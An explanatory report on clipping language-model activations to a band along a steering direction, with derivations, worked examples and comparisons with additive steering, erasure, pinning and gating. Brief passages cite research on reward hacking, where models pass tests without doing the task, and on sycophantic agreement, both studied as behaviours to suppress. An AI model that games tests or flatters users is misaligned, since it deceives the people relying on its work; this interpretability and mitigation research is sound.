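# Clipping activations to a band along a steering direction

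## What a steering direction is and what can be read from it

Clipping activations is a technique for controlling a large language model while it runs. Software reads one number from the model's internal state and corrects the state only when that number is outside its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) called the best-known version "activation capping" in *The Assistant Axis* and used it to keep chat models from slipping out of their default character as a helpful assistant.

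### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which changes it a little. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in Lu and colleagues' experiments, has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

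The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a token's activations at successive layers as states of one running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back into it. So at any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the numbers the model looks up for that token before it computes anything) and the output of every layer so far.

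Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit made at one layer remains in later layers unless one of them adds the opposite. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information from one token's stream to another's, so an edit at one token can also affect all the text the model generates afterwards.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect any single dimension to stand for, say, politeness. Since layers read and write through linear maps, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Individual dimensions therefore have no special standing. A direction, which mixes all the dimensions in fixed proportions, keeps its role when rotated with the space, so researchers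 look for behaviours along directions.

### Projection: one number from a vector

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A *unit vector* has length 1. The dot product of an activation h with a unit vector v is the *projection* of h onto v, which is the signed length of h's component along v.

In two dimensions this is quick to do by hand. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and an activation h = (2, 1). Then

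h · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

With the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has the projection 2.0. It splits into a part along v, which is 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to v. The activation (−2, 1) has the projection −0.4, so it extends slightly in the opposite direction. The dot product equals the projection here because v has unit length. Replacing v with (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way but is twice as long, would double the first dot product to 4.0 without changing the activation.

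The formula is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries. Reducing an activation to a single number discards a great deal of information. For example, (−2, 4) and (2, 1) both have the projection 2.0 on v, even though they are far apart.

### Finding the direction by difference in means

The usual way to find v is to average and subtract. One collects activations from text that shows a behaviour and from text that does not, takes the mean of each set, subtracts the second mean from the first, and divides the result by its own length:

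d = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

v = d / ‖d‖

Suppose the activations with the behaviour are (5, 4) and (3, 6), and those without it are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as in the example above. The projections on v are 6.2 and 6.6 for the activations with the behaviour, and 1.2 and 1.6 for those without it, so the direction separates the two sets. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, which is much closer to the examples without the behaviour.

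Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They ran each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter in each run and averaged the differences over many questions. The two versions of a question differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction cancels topic and wording. Lu and colleagues use the same method on much less closely matched text. They subtract a model's average activation while role-playing from its average activation as the default assistant, and call the result the Assistant Axis.

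The direction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, so it matters how closely they are matched. Length, syntax, answer format and shared vocabulary often differ along with the behaviour, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may then encode these artefacts. Even careful pairing does not fully remove the problem. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from limited data can pick up other features that occur with the intended one.

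Where in the text the activations are collected substantially affects how well the resulting vector steers. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and varied only the source of the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model answered, steered successfully 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour, with no prompt in front, succeeded 20% of the time. They interpret this to mean that the useful signal lies in what the model is about to do, and that text which merely contains the behaviour is a poor source of it.

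A difference of means cannot detect a behaviour that changes the spread of the activations but not their mean. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) try to fix this limitation in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*.

Difference in means has held up well against more elaborate methods. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared it with logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, on activations from true and false statements. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two classes, so its direction tilts away from any other feature that overlaps with truth, while the difference in means does not tilt this way. The two methods generalised about equally well to new statements, but the paper reports that difference in means found directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

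### The assumption behind it, and the gap between reading and changing

All of this assumes that a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Clipping needs the version stated in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), that the projection on v should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several properties that do not fit along a single direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single projection can put in order. Whether a property looks linear can also depend on how researchers define it. In a small model of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your"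 stones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Nothing could refute the general claim that *some* features are linear. This seems right, and it means that the success of other directions is little evidence for a new one.

A direction can also pass this test and still be useless for control. Classifiers provide evidence that a feature can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model's later computation uses it, and Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims.

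Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 matching questions about real ones. A difference-in-means direction separated the two groups perfectly. Adding this direction to the activations led to fewer refusals to answer and more fabrication, whereas it should have led to more refusals if the model itself used the direction to respond to unfamiliar names. The direction was almost perpendicular to another one that they had built from the output weights of typical refusal words.

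The same team did find a behaviour that a single direction could be used both to detect and to change. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. One direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it at moderate strength removed the markers every time. This direction also came from the model's output weights. The direction computed from activations by difference in means was nearly perpendicular to it, so the result doesn't support that method.

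These are small models and simple behaviours, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But other work finds the same gap. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), the audience's expertise could be read from the activations, but steering along its direction had no effect, while steering along other directions shifted behaviour as predicted. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports at most partial shifts from steering along directions that detect empathy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) may have the most informative result. The researchers restricted their classifiers to the parts of activation space with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. This suggests that much of what helps a classifier has little influence on what the model does next.

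Clipping uses the activation's projection on v to decide whether to intervene, then moves the activation along v, so the gap between reading and control matters in practice. If v were good for reading but bad for control, clipping would intervene at the right moments but achieve nothing, or backfire as in the Norlandia case. Before clipping along their own direction, Lu and colleagues tested its causal effect by adding it to the activations and watching behaviour change.

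### Additive steering

Adding a direction is the older practice, and the one from which clipping departed. *Additive steering* replaces every treated activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. If v has unit length, the projection rises by exactly α, which is why *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) normalises its vectors before using them.

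Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from just one pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They scaled the vector and added it while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love instead of the insult it produced without steering. Panickssery and colleagues added the same multiple of their averaged vectors at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed to eat only dessert, Llama 2 7B endorsed the plan if they added the sycophancy vector and advised against it if they subtracted the vector. Larger multiples made the text worse, so they had to keep α within limits.

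A fixed α shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of the method, since the result depends partly on how much of the behaviour was already present. In the two-dimensional example, α = 3 raises the average activation without the behaviour from 1.4 to 4.4, which may be what one wants. It also raises the average activation with the behaviour from 6.4 to 9.4, higher than any of the examples, though that activation needed no correction. Clipping with a lower limit of 4.4 would also raise the first to 4.4 but would leave the second at 6.4.

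### Places of control, and some names

Steering and clipping change a model's activations while it computes. *Prompting* instead adds instructions to the model's input, often in an operator-written system prompt that precedes the conversation. An *output filter* is a separate check that lets the model's text through, blocks it or replaces it. Unlike further training, none of these methods changes the model's weights.

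Clipping leaves projections unchanged if they fall within the *band*, an interval that may be open at one end. In this report, the band's lower edge is its *floor* and its upper edge is its *cap*, because a cap in everyday English is an upper limit. This corrects the published vocabulary, in which "cap" can also mean a lower limit. The method that Lu and colleagues published in January 2026 as "activation capping" sets a floor, raising projections that are too low and leaving high ones unchanged, and their footnote to the formula uses the term "minimum cap". Here, "activation capping" refers only to their method.

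## The clipping operation and its geometry

Clipping needs a unit steering direction v and a band with a floor a and a cap b. For each activation h, software computes the projection p = v · h and replaces h with

h′ = h + (clip(p, a, b) − p)v.

clip(p, a, b) equals a when p is below a, b when p is above b, and p otherwise. When p is inside the band, the difference clip(p, a, b) − p is zero and h does not change. When p is outside the band, the difference is the signed distance from p to the nearest edge, and h moves by that distance along v.

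Taking the dot product of the new activation with v confirms that the projection lands where it should:

v · h′ = p + (clip(p, a, b) − p)(v · v) = clip(p, a, b).

The last step uses v · v = 1, which holds only for a unit vector.

### Floors, caps and the published formula

A band with no upper edge leaves only the floor, and the rule becomes

h′ = h + max(0, a − p)v.

A band with no lower edge leaves only the cap:

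h′ = h − max(0, p − b)v.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They worked on reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task the test was meant to measure. They set a cap along a direction associated with hacking, and a floor along a direction associated with the model's references to a written list of rules against hacking.

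Reversing v turns a cap into a floor. The projection of h on −v is −p, so a cap of 6 on v makes the same edit as a floor of −6 on −v. Whether a method uses a cap or a floor therefore depends on which sign its designers chose for the direction.

Lu and colleagues pointed theirs towards the default assistant. Their formula for activation capping is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is another notation for the projection p, and τ is the threshold. If p is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing happens. If p is below τ, the minimum is the negative number p − τ, and subtracting (p − τ)v is the same as adding (τ − p)v. This is the floor formula with a = τ. Replacing min with max gives the cap.

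### A worked example

Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (1, −2, 5) and the band from 2 to 6. The projection is

p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0 × 5 = −1.

The projection is 3 below the floor, so clipping adds 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0). The new activation is (2.8, 0.4, 5), and its projection is 1.68 + 0.32 = 2.

The edit changed the first two entries by amounts proportional to the corresponding entries of v. Subtracting the component along v leaves (1.6, −1.2, 5) both before and after the edit. Clipping never changes this remainder, which contains everything about the activation except its component along v.

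The formula gives the wrong result if the direction does not have unit length. Suppose someone uses w = 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The dot product w · h is −2 and the matching floor is 4, so the shortfall is 6. The formula then adds 6w = (7.2, 9.6, 0) and produces (8.2, 7.6, 5), whose dot product with w is 22 instead of 4. In general, the formula multiplies the intended correction by the squared length of the direction, which is 4 here.

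If there is also a cap, the error can grow with each application. The cap of 6 on v corresponds to 12 on w, so a second application starts 10 above the cap, overshoots again and ends at −18, and a third ends at 70.

Real steering directions can be much longer than w. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis of Qwen 3 32B from English text and found a length of about 23 at layer 32. Its square is over 500, so an activation one unit below its floor would end up more than 500 units above it. Implementing the activation capping formula therefore requires dividing the axis by its length first.

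### The nearest point of a slab

All activations with the same projection form a *hyperplane*, a flat surface perpendicular to v. In three dimensions it is an ordinary plane. The activations with projections from a to b fill a *slab*, the space between two parallel hyperplanes. With only a floor or only a cap, the region is a half-space, which extends without limit on one side of a single hyperplane.

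Clipping moves an activation to the nearest point of the slab. To prove this, suppose that p is below a, and let x be any point of the slab. The move from h to x splits into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

x − h = tv + w, with v · w = 0.

The projection of x is p + t, and it must be at least a, so t is at least a − p. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the move is

‖x − h‖² = t² + ‖w‖² ≥ (a − p)².

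The two sides are equal only if t = a − p and w = 0, which gives the clipped activation x = h + (a − p)v. The argument for p above b is the same with the signs reversed, and if h is already in the slab, the nearest point is h itself. Clipping is therefore the smallest change to the activation, in Euclidean distance, that brings its projection into the band.

Clipping an activation twice has the same effect as clipping it once, because after the first clip its projection onto the steering direction is already in the band.

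Clipping also never moves two activations further apart. It doesn't change their components perpendicular to v, and clipping their components along v to the same interval either brings those closer together or leaves the distance between them unchanged. A small difference between two inputs therefore doesn't grow at the clipping step, although later layers may still amplify it.

Clipping can greatly reduce the distance between two activations, which loses information. For example, two activations that differ only in their projections onto the steering direction, −1 and −9, are 8 apart before clipping to the band from 2 to 6 and identical afterwards. Later layers cannot recover from them how far each one was outside the band.

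### What normalisation does to the unchanged components

Clipping leaves the remainder unchanged in the residual stream, but in most current models the next layer first copies the activation and rescales the copy to a standard size. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models divide the copy by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a fixed learned number. If clipping has made the activation longer, this step divides every component by a larger number, including the components that clipping did not change.

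In the worked example, clipping raises the activation's length from √30 = 5.48 to √33 = 5.74. The third entry stays at 5, but after rescaling to unit length it is 5/5.48 = 0.913 without clipping and 5/5.74 = 0.870 with it, so it reaches the next layer about 5% smaller. All other components at right angles to v shrink by the same factor, so their proportions to one another stay the same.

Clipping changes the activation's squared length by the new projection squared minus the old one squared, here 2² − (−1)² = 3. This change can also be negative. For example, raising a projection from −4 to 2 shortens the activation, and normalisation then makes the other components larger.

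The effect is usually small unless the correction is large. In the example, clipping moves the activation by 3, more than half its length. Raising a projection from zero to a tenth of the activation's length would shrink the other components by 0.5%, and raising it to three tenths would shrink them by about 4%.

Restoring the original length after clipping would undo part of the correction. Multiplying (2.8, 0.4, 5) by 5.48/5.74 brings its length back to 5.48 but lowers its projection to 1.91, which is below the floor again. This rescaling also shrinks the third entry in the residual stream itself, which clipping did not do.

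### Length, angle and where the concept lies

The projection is a product of two quantities:

p = ‖h‖ cos θ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and θ is its angle to v. The cosine measures how closely the activation points along v, from −1 to 1, whatever its length.

An activation can therefore cross a threshold without changing direction. The clipped activation (2.8, 0.4, 5) has a projection of 2, which is the floor. An activation that points the same way but is 10% shorter has a projection of 1.8, and clipping would raise it to 2. One more than three times as long would exceed the cap of 6. Whether this is a defect depends on whether an activation's length is related to the behaviour.

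Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear classifiers to recognise the concept: one on the full activation, one on the activation rescaled to unit length, and one on the length alone.

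Discarding the activations' length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, for example, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 88.5% with full activations and 88.4% with unit-length ones. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

I find this convincing for the concepts tested, though the Gemma results are weaker evidence because even a classifier given the full activation reached only 58% accuracy on truthfulness. None of the four datasets covers a model's persona or its behavior over a long task, where clipping has mainly been used so far. The result is also about what a classifier can read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses.

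If it does carry over, a fixed threshold on the projection amounts to a varying threshold on the concept. An activation of length 5.74 needs a cosine of 0.35 to reach a floor of 2, while one twice as long needs only 0.17. How much this matters depends on how much lengths vary in practice, which Aparin and Gaintseva also measured, three quarters of the way through each model:

| Tokens measured | Instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models | Gemma 2 9B |
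|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 6–9% | 53% |
| Tokens the model generates | 11–16% | 21% |
| All prompt tokens together | 140–479% | 100% |

*Standard deviation of activation length, as a share of the mean length.*

The problem looks modest for text generated by the Llama and Qwen models. If the standard deviation of activation length is 12.5% of the mean, an activation one standard deviation shorter than average needs a cosine 14% higher than an average one to reach the same floor, and an activation one standard deviation longer needs a cosine 11% lower. Lengths vary much more across pooled prompt tokens, largely because the first token in these models has an unusual length. A threshold that suits generated text may therefore correspond to a quite different cosine on prompt tokens.

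Setting the threshold on the cosine avoids this. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) did so in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, while training a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours hidden in it by earlier training. They penalised the add-on whenever the cosine with a "coherent English" direction fell below a floor, which they describe as similar to activation capping. However, the floor is used only in training and doesn't edit activations when the finished model runs. They also subtract an average activation before computing the cosine, so the cosine doesn't depend on the length of the resulting vector but can still depend on the length of the original activation.

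Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments are also relevant to whether to restore an activation's length after an edit. They rotated activations to a chosen cosine with the steering direction, then multiplied the result by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the damage with *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Target cosine | Perplexity at original length | Perplexity at 1.2 times the length |
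|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

*Perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets.*

The extra length had little effect on the steered behaviour, which varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the factors at any given cosine. It improved fluency under strong steering, and Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that strictly preserving length is not always right. But the improvement was from 152 times normal perplexity to 84 times, and the model is about equally useless at both levels. At milder settings, where the model still works, length hardly mattered. This suggests that the small increase in length from clipping is harmless and that restoring the original length would gain nothing.

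### The shortest move need not be the most natural one

The proof above measures distance the same way in every direction, but activations vary more in some directions than in others, and their components are correlated. If two components normally rise together, raising only one produces a combination that rarely occurs in the model. Clipping changes only the component along v, so it has this effect whenever that component is correlated with one orthogonal to v.

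*Mahalanobis distance* takes these correlations into account. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, a square table of how strongly each pair of components varies together. The length of a move δ is

‖δ‖_Σ = √(δ · Σ⁻¹δ),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. A move is short by this measure if it follows the activations' usual pattern of variation, and long if it goes against that pattern. Meek and colleagues use this length to compare how strongly different interventions disturb a model.

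Suppose that the projection has to change by c, so that v · δ = c. Many moves achieve this, and the best one has the smallest value of δ · Σ⁻¹δ. At the minimum, the gradient of this quantity, 2Σ⁻¹δ, must be parallel to v. Otherwise one could slide along the hyperplane, keep the projection fixed and still reduce the cost. So Σ⁻¹δ = λv for some number λ, which gives δ = λΣv. The condition v · δ = c then fixes λ:

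δ = c Σv / (v · Σv).

The cost has a single lowest point because it is bowl-shaped, so this is the minimum. The corresponding version of clipping is

h′ = h + (clip(p, a, b) − p) Σv / (v · Σv).

This variant changes the same activations as ordinary clipping and gives them the same projections, but it moves them along Σv. It therefore also adjusts the other components by the amounts linear regression would predict from the change in projection.

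Take two components, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Let v = (1, 0), so the aim is to raise the first component by 1. Then

- Σv = (1, 0.8) and v · Σv = 1, so the best move is (1, 0.8). Its Mahalanobis length is 1.
- Ordinary clipping makes the move (1, 0). Its Mahalanobis length is √(1/(1 − 0.8²)) = √2.78 = 1.67.

When the first component rises by 1, the second rises by 0.8 on average, but clipping leaves it unchanged. Given the second component, the first has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so a step of 1 is 1/0.6 = 1.67 of these standard deviations. Clipping matches the usual joint change only when Σv is parallel to v, which means the component along v is uncorrelated with every component orthogonal to v.

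This does not make Σv the better choice, because it also moves the activation towards whatever correlated with v in the sample. If the assistant-like answers in the sample were mostly about programming, the correction would also push the model slightly towards programming. The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate, since it has 25 million entries when the activations have 5,000.

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to keep the activation's alignment with all other features as steady as possible. They penalize a move δ by δ · Σδ, using Σ where Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹. Their Σ is the second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance matrix if the activations average to zero. Moves in directions where activations vary a lot therefore get a large penalty by their measure but a small one by Mahalanobis distance.

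Their method also fixes the activation's length. Without that constraint, the same derivation as above shows that the best move is along Σ⁻¹v, which is (1, −0.8) in the example. The second component now decreases, to cancel the increase that would otherwise occur in correlated features.

| What the cost penalises | Cost of a move δ | Direction of the best move | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
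| Every change equally (clipping) | δ · δ | v | (1, 0) |
| Unusual combinations (Mahalanobis) | δ · Σ⁻¹δ | Σv | (1, 0.8) |
| Changes to other features (Nguyen and colleagues, with length left free) | δ · Σδ | Σ⁻¹v | (1, −0.8) |

So two reasonable definitions of a gentle correction move the second component in opposite directions, and clipping lies halfway between them. Another option is to penalise changes in the model's predictions. *FishBack* (2026) derives the best move under this penalty in the same way, using a matrix that measures how much each move changes the prediction.

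Some evidence favours the measure of damage used by Nguyen and colleagues. On Qwen 2.5 14B, they found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Their method also preserved performance and steered more successfully than the shortest rotation to the same cosine, which is the counterpart of clipping when length is fixed.

Aparin and Gaintseva provide a smaller piece of evidence. They took activations already rotated to the target cosine and turned the remainder slightly, keeping length and cosine fixed. A turn of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by 22–23% on average. Turning towards directions of high variance raised it most, by 32–43%, as one would expect if changes in those directions are the harmful ones. These increases also support leaving the remainder unchanged, as clipping does. However, they ran only two cases with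 high-variance directions and did not try Σv itself.

All the moves in the table are straight lines, but the natural path is sometimes curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examined steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Straight-line steering moved the activations far from where they normally lie. Steering along a curved surface fitted to real activations gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones. Replacing v with Σv would not solve this problem, because a covariance matrix cannot capture such a curve.

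I expect the choice among these directions to matter little when the correction is small. It matters more as corrections grow, and clipping with a floor makes its largest corrections to the activations furthest below the floor.

### Why later layers can undo a correction

Clipping guarantees a projection inside the band only at the point where it acts. The next layer adds its own output u to the residual stream, so the projection becomes

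v · (h′ + u) = clip(p, a, b) + v · u.

In the worked example, clipping raised the projection to 2. If the next layer's output has a projection of −1.5, the total drops to 0.5, which is below the floor again. This is quite likely to happen when the conversation itself lowered the projection, because later layers can still attend to the same text.

*Stories in Space* (2026) shows an edit fading in this way. Steering at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so the researchers measured the steered property at later layers. The edit had taken effect at the chosen layer but disappeared a few layers later. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

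They attribute the fading to *self-repair*, a model's tendency to compensate for damage to its internal computation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier work on self-repair after researchers delete part of a model's computation. One study it cites traces self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to neurons that counteract the deletion. If a deletion shortens the activation, normalisation enlarges everything that remains, which is the 5% effect in reverse.

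An edit does not always fade, but it may need to persist through many layers to have any effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the edit into some other lasting change, behaviour would have stayed different after the subtraction. In all fourteen cases tested, on a Qwen model and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network. The first layers at which much of the effect survived were 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. A correction that the next few layers cancel would therefore probably not change the output.

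Lu and colleagues likewise found that they had to clip at several layers at once to get useful effects. Clipping the same activation twice is redundant, but clipping again at a later layer is not, because the activation has changed since the last clip and they compute a separate Assistant Axis for every layer. After the last clipped layer, the projection can leave the band.

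## How clipping differs from adding, erasing and fixing a component

Besides clipping, three common ways to change an activation along a steering direction v are adding a fixed amount, erasing the component along v, and fixing that component at a chosen value. The table applies all four methods to three activations with projections p of −1, 4 and 9.

| Operation | New activation | −1 becomes | 4 becomes | 9 becomes |
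|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 | h + 3v | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Erasure | h − pv | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinning at 4 | h + (4 − p)v | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clipping to the band from 2 to 6 | h + (clip(p, 2, 6) − p)v | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All four operations leave the components at right angles to v unchanged, but they affect the variation along v differently. Addition preserves it exactly, since projections that were 5 apart stay 5 apart. However, it also raises the activations at 4 and 9, which were not too low, and leaves both above the cap of 6. Erasure and pinning each remove the variation by giving all three activations the same projection.

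Clipping keeps the variation inside the band and removes the variation outside it, so the outer two projections end up 4 apart instead of 10. It can make two projections equal, as when 7 and 9 both become 6, but it never reverses their order. It is the only one of the four operations that leaves a whole range of projections unchanged. Pinning at 4, for example, leaves an activation unchanged only if its projection is already exactly 4.

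Pinning is clipping to a band of zero width, and erasure is pinning at zero. A band wide enough to include every projection changes nothing. The width of the band therefore determines how much natural variation remains. Addition doesn't correspond to any band width, because the size of its correction doesn't depend on the projection p.

### What adding, erasing and pinning are for

Addition is useful when the whole distribution of projections needs to move. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied models that can answer either directly or after long written reasoning. They subtracted the average activation in direct mode from the average in thinking mode, then added twice that difference to the activation at every token that Qwen3 8B generated in direct mode. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17.8% to 45.1%, compared with 55.7% in thinking mode.

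Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering the whole sequence can harm a model's output however carefully one chooses the strength. Their method adds a vector to only a few prompt tokens, which it selects by their position in the text, whereas clipping selects tokens by their projection onto the steering direction.

Erasure is meant to remove a behaviour, such as refusing requests, and its strength can't be adjusted. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) object that it can't partially suppress a behaviour, and that it destroys the meaning negative projections can carry.

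A projection of zero also need not mean that the behaviour is absent. In Liu and Honavar's measurements of Qwen3 8B, the average activation has length 77.0 in direct mode and 72.3 in thinking mode, with an angle of 11.3° between the two. These figures give an average projection on the thinking direction of about −30 in direct mode and −15 in thinking mode. Erasing this direction to suppress thinking would move the activations the wrong way. It would set every projection to 0, which is further along the direction than the thinking-mode average. A cap at −30 would avoid this problem because it is based on measured projections.

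Pinning gives an experimenter exact control over one quantity. Researchers often use it with *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. To pin a feature at strength c, they replace h with

h′ = h + (c − f)d,

where f is the feature's current strength and d is its direction. This resembles pinning a projection, but the autoencoder computes f with its own weights and a threshold, so f is generally not the dot product of h and d. Most features are inactive on most tokens. Where f is 0, the formula adds cd whatever the projection on d was, so at those tokens pinning a feature is the same as additive steering.

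### Pinning against a constant shift

Liu and Honavar also directly compared pinning with a constant shift. They wanted to know why further training in direct mode improves a model's answers in that mode. They suspected that the trained models were partly reverting to thinking, and tested this by reversing the movement along the thinking direction.

They used 15 trained versions of three models: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B and MiniCPM4.1 8B. For each version, they measured how far training had moved the average projection at layer 20. The constant shift subtracted this average movement from every generated token. Pinning set every token's projection to the original model's average. Both methods are meant to produce the same average projection, but only the constant shift keeps the variation from token to token. Each version attempted 120 competition problems 16 times each.

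| | Accuracy | Reasoning markers per 1,000 tokens | Answers with heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 17.3% | 3.4 | 15.8% |
| After further training | 30.4% | 7.2 | 14.7% |
| Trained, with constant shift | 22.6% | 4.8 | 21.7% |
| Trained, with pinning | 24.0% | 5.8 | 24.5% |

*Averages over the 15 versions. Reasoning markers are words such as "wait" and "alternatively".*

The aim was to remove the effect of thinking, so lower accuracy means the intervention removed more. The constant shift removed about 60% of the accuracy gained in training, and pinning removed about 49%. Pinning also did more damage, raising the share of answers stuck in repetition by 9.8 percentage points, against 7.0 for the shift. Pinning holds every token at one projection, and Liu and Honavar think that flattening the variation this way makes the text less coherent without removing more of the thinking.

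They suggest that a better intervention would reach the same average while staying within states the model could have produced by itself. A band is an obvious candidate because it leaves ordinary variation alone, but they did not test one, and their result does not show which part of the variation matters. A band would preserve the useful part if it is the ordinary movement around the average, but clipping would remove it too if it lies in rare, extreme projections, perhaps at the tokens where the model changes its approach.

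Pinning may also have removed less because it moved some tokens towards thinking. Those tokens must already have been below the original model's average, so pinning raised them, whereas a cap at that average would have left them where they were. A cap would also have produced a lower average projection than either method tested, so a fair comparison would need to adjust the cap until the averages matched.

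The differences are also small, at 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and 2.8 of repetition, and they are averages over versions that behaved very differently. With the constant shift, the share of heavily repetitive answers ranged from 4.5% to 51.9% across versions, and six of the 15 versions had gained nothing useful from training. The experiment is therefore a fairly weak reason to prefer a band to a fixed value.

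It may also matter that training had moved the average projection, since a constant shift can reverse that kind of change. Meek and colleagues chose a cap for reward hacking because they suspected that brief spikes mattered more than a sustained rise. They had seen projections on their hacking direction swing sharply shortly before the model hacked a test or wrote about doing so. In the example at the start of this section, clipping lowers a spike from 9 to 6. Subtracting 3 everywhere would do that too, but it would also lower an ordinary projection of 4 to 1, below the floor.

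The best direction may depend on the operation as well. Meek and colleagues optimised some of their steering vectors directly instead of averaging activations. Using the same examples and objective, they trained one vector with addition in place and another with the cap in place, so each could adapt to the operation it would later be used with.

### Switching a fixed push on

*Gated steering* adds the steering vector only under some condition. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the general rule as

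h′ = h + α g(h) v,

where the gate g(h) is a number from 0 to 1. They describe two existing versions. In CAST, the gate is 1 if the activation aligns closely enough with a separate "condition" direction, and 0 otherwise. In DSAS, the gate is the output of a classifier, so the push grows with the strength of the unwanted behaviour.

Clipping with a floor of 2 raises every lower projection to exactly 2, whereas a gate that adds 3 to any projection of 2 or less raises them all by the same amount. The two methods give the same result for projections of −1, 4 and 9, which become 2, 4 and 9. But the gate turns 1.9 into 4.9, which is higher than the projection that started at 4, and it turns −9 into −6, which is still far below the floor.

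A floor is in fact a special case of the general rule, with a gate proportional to the shortfall:

g(h) = max(0, a − p)/α.

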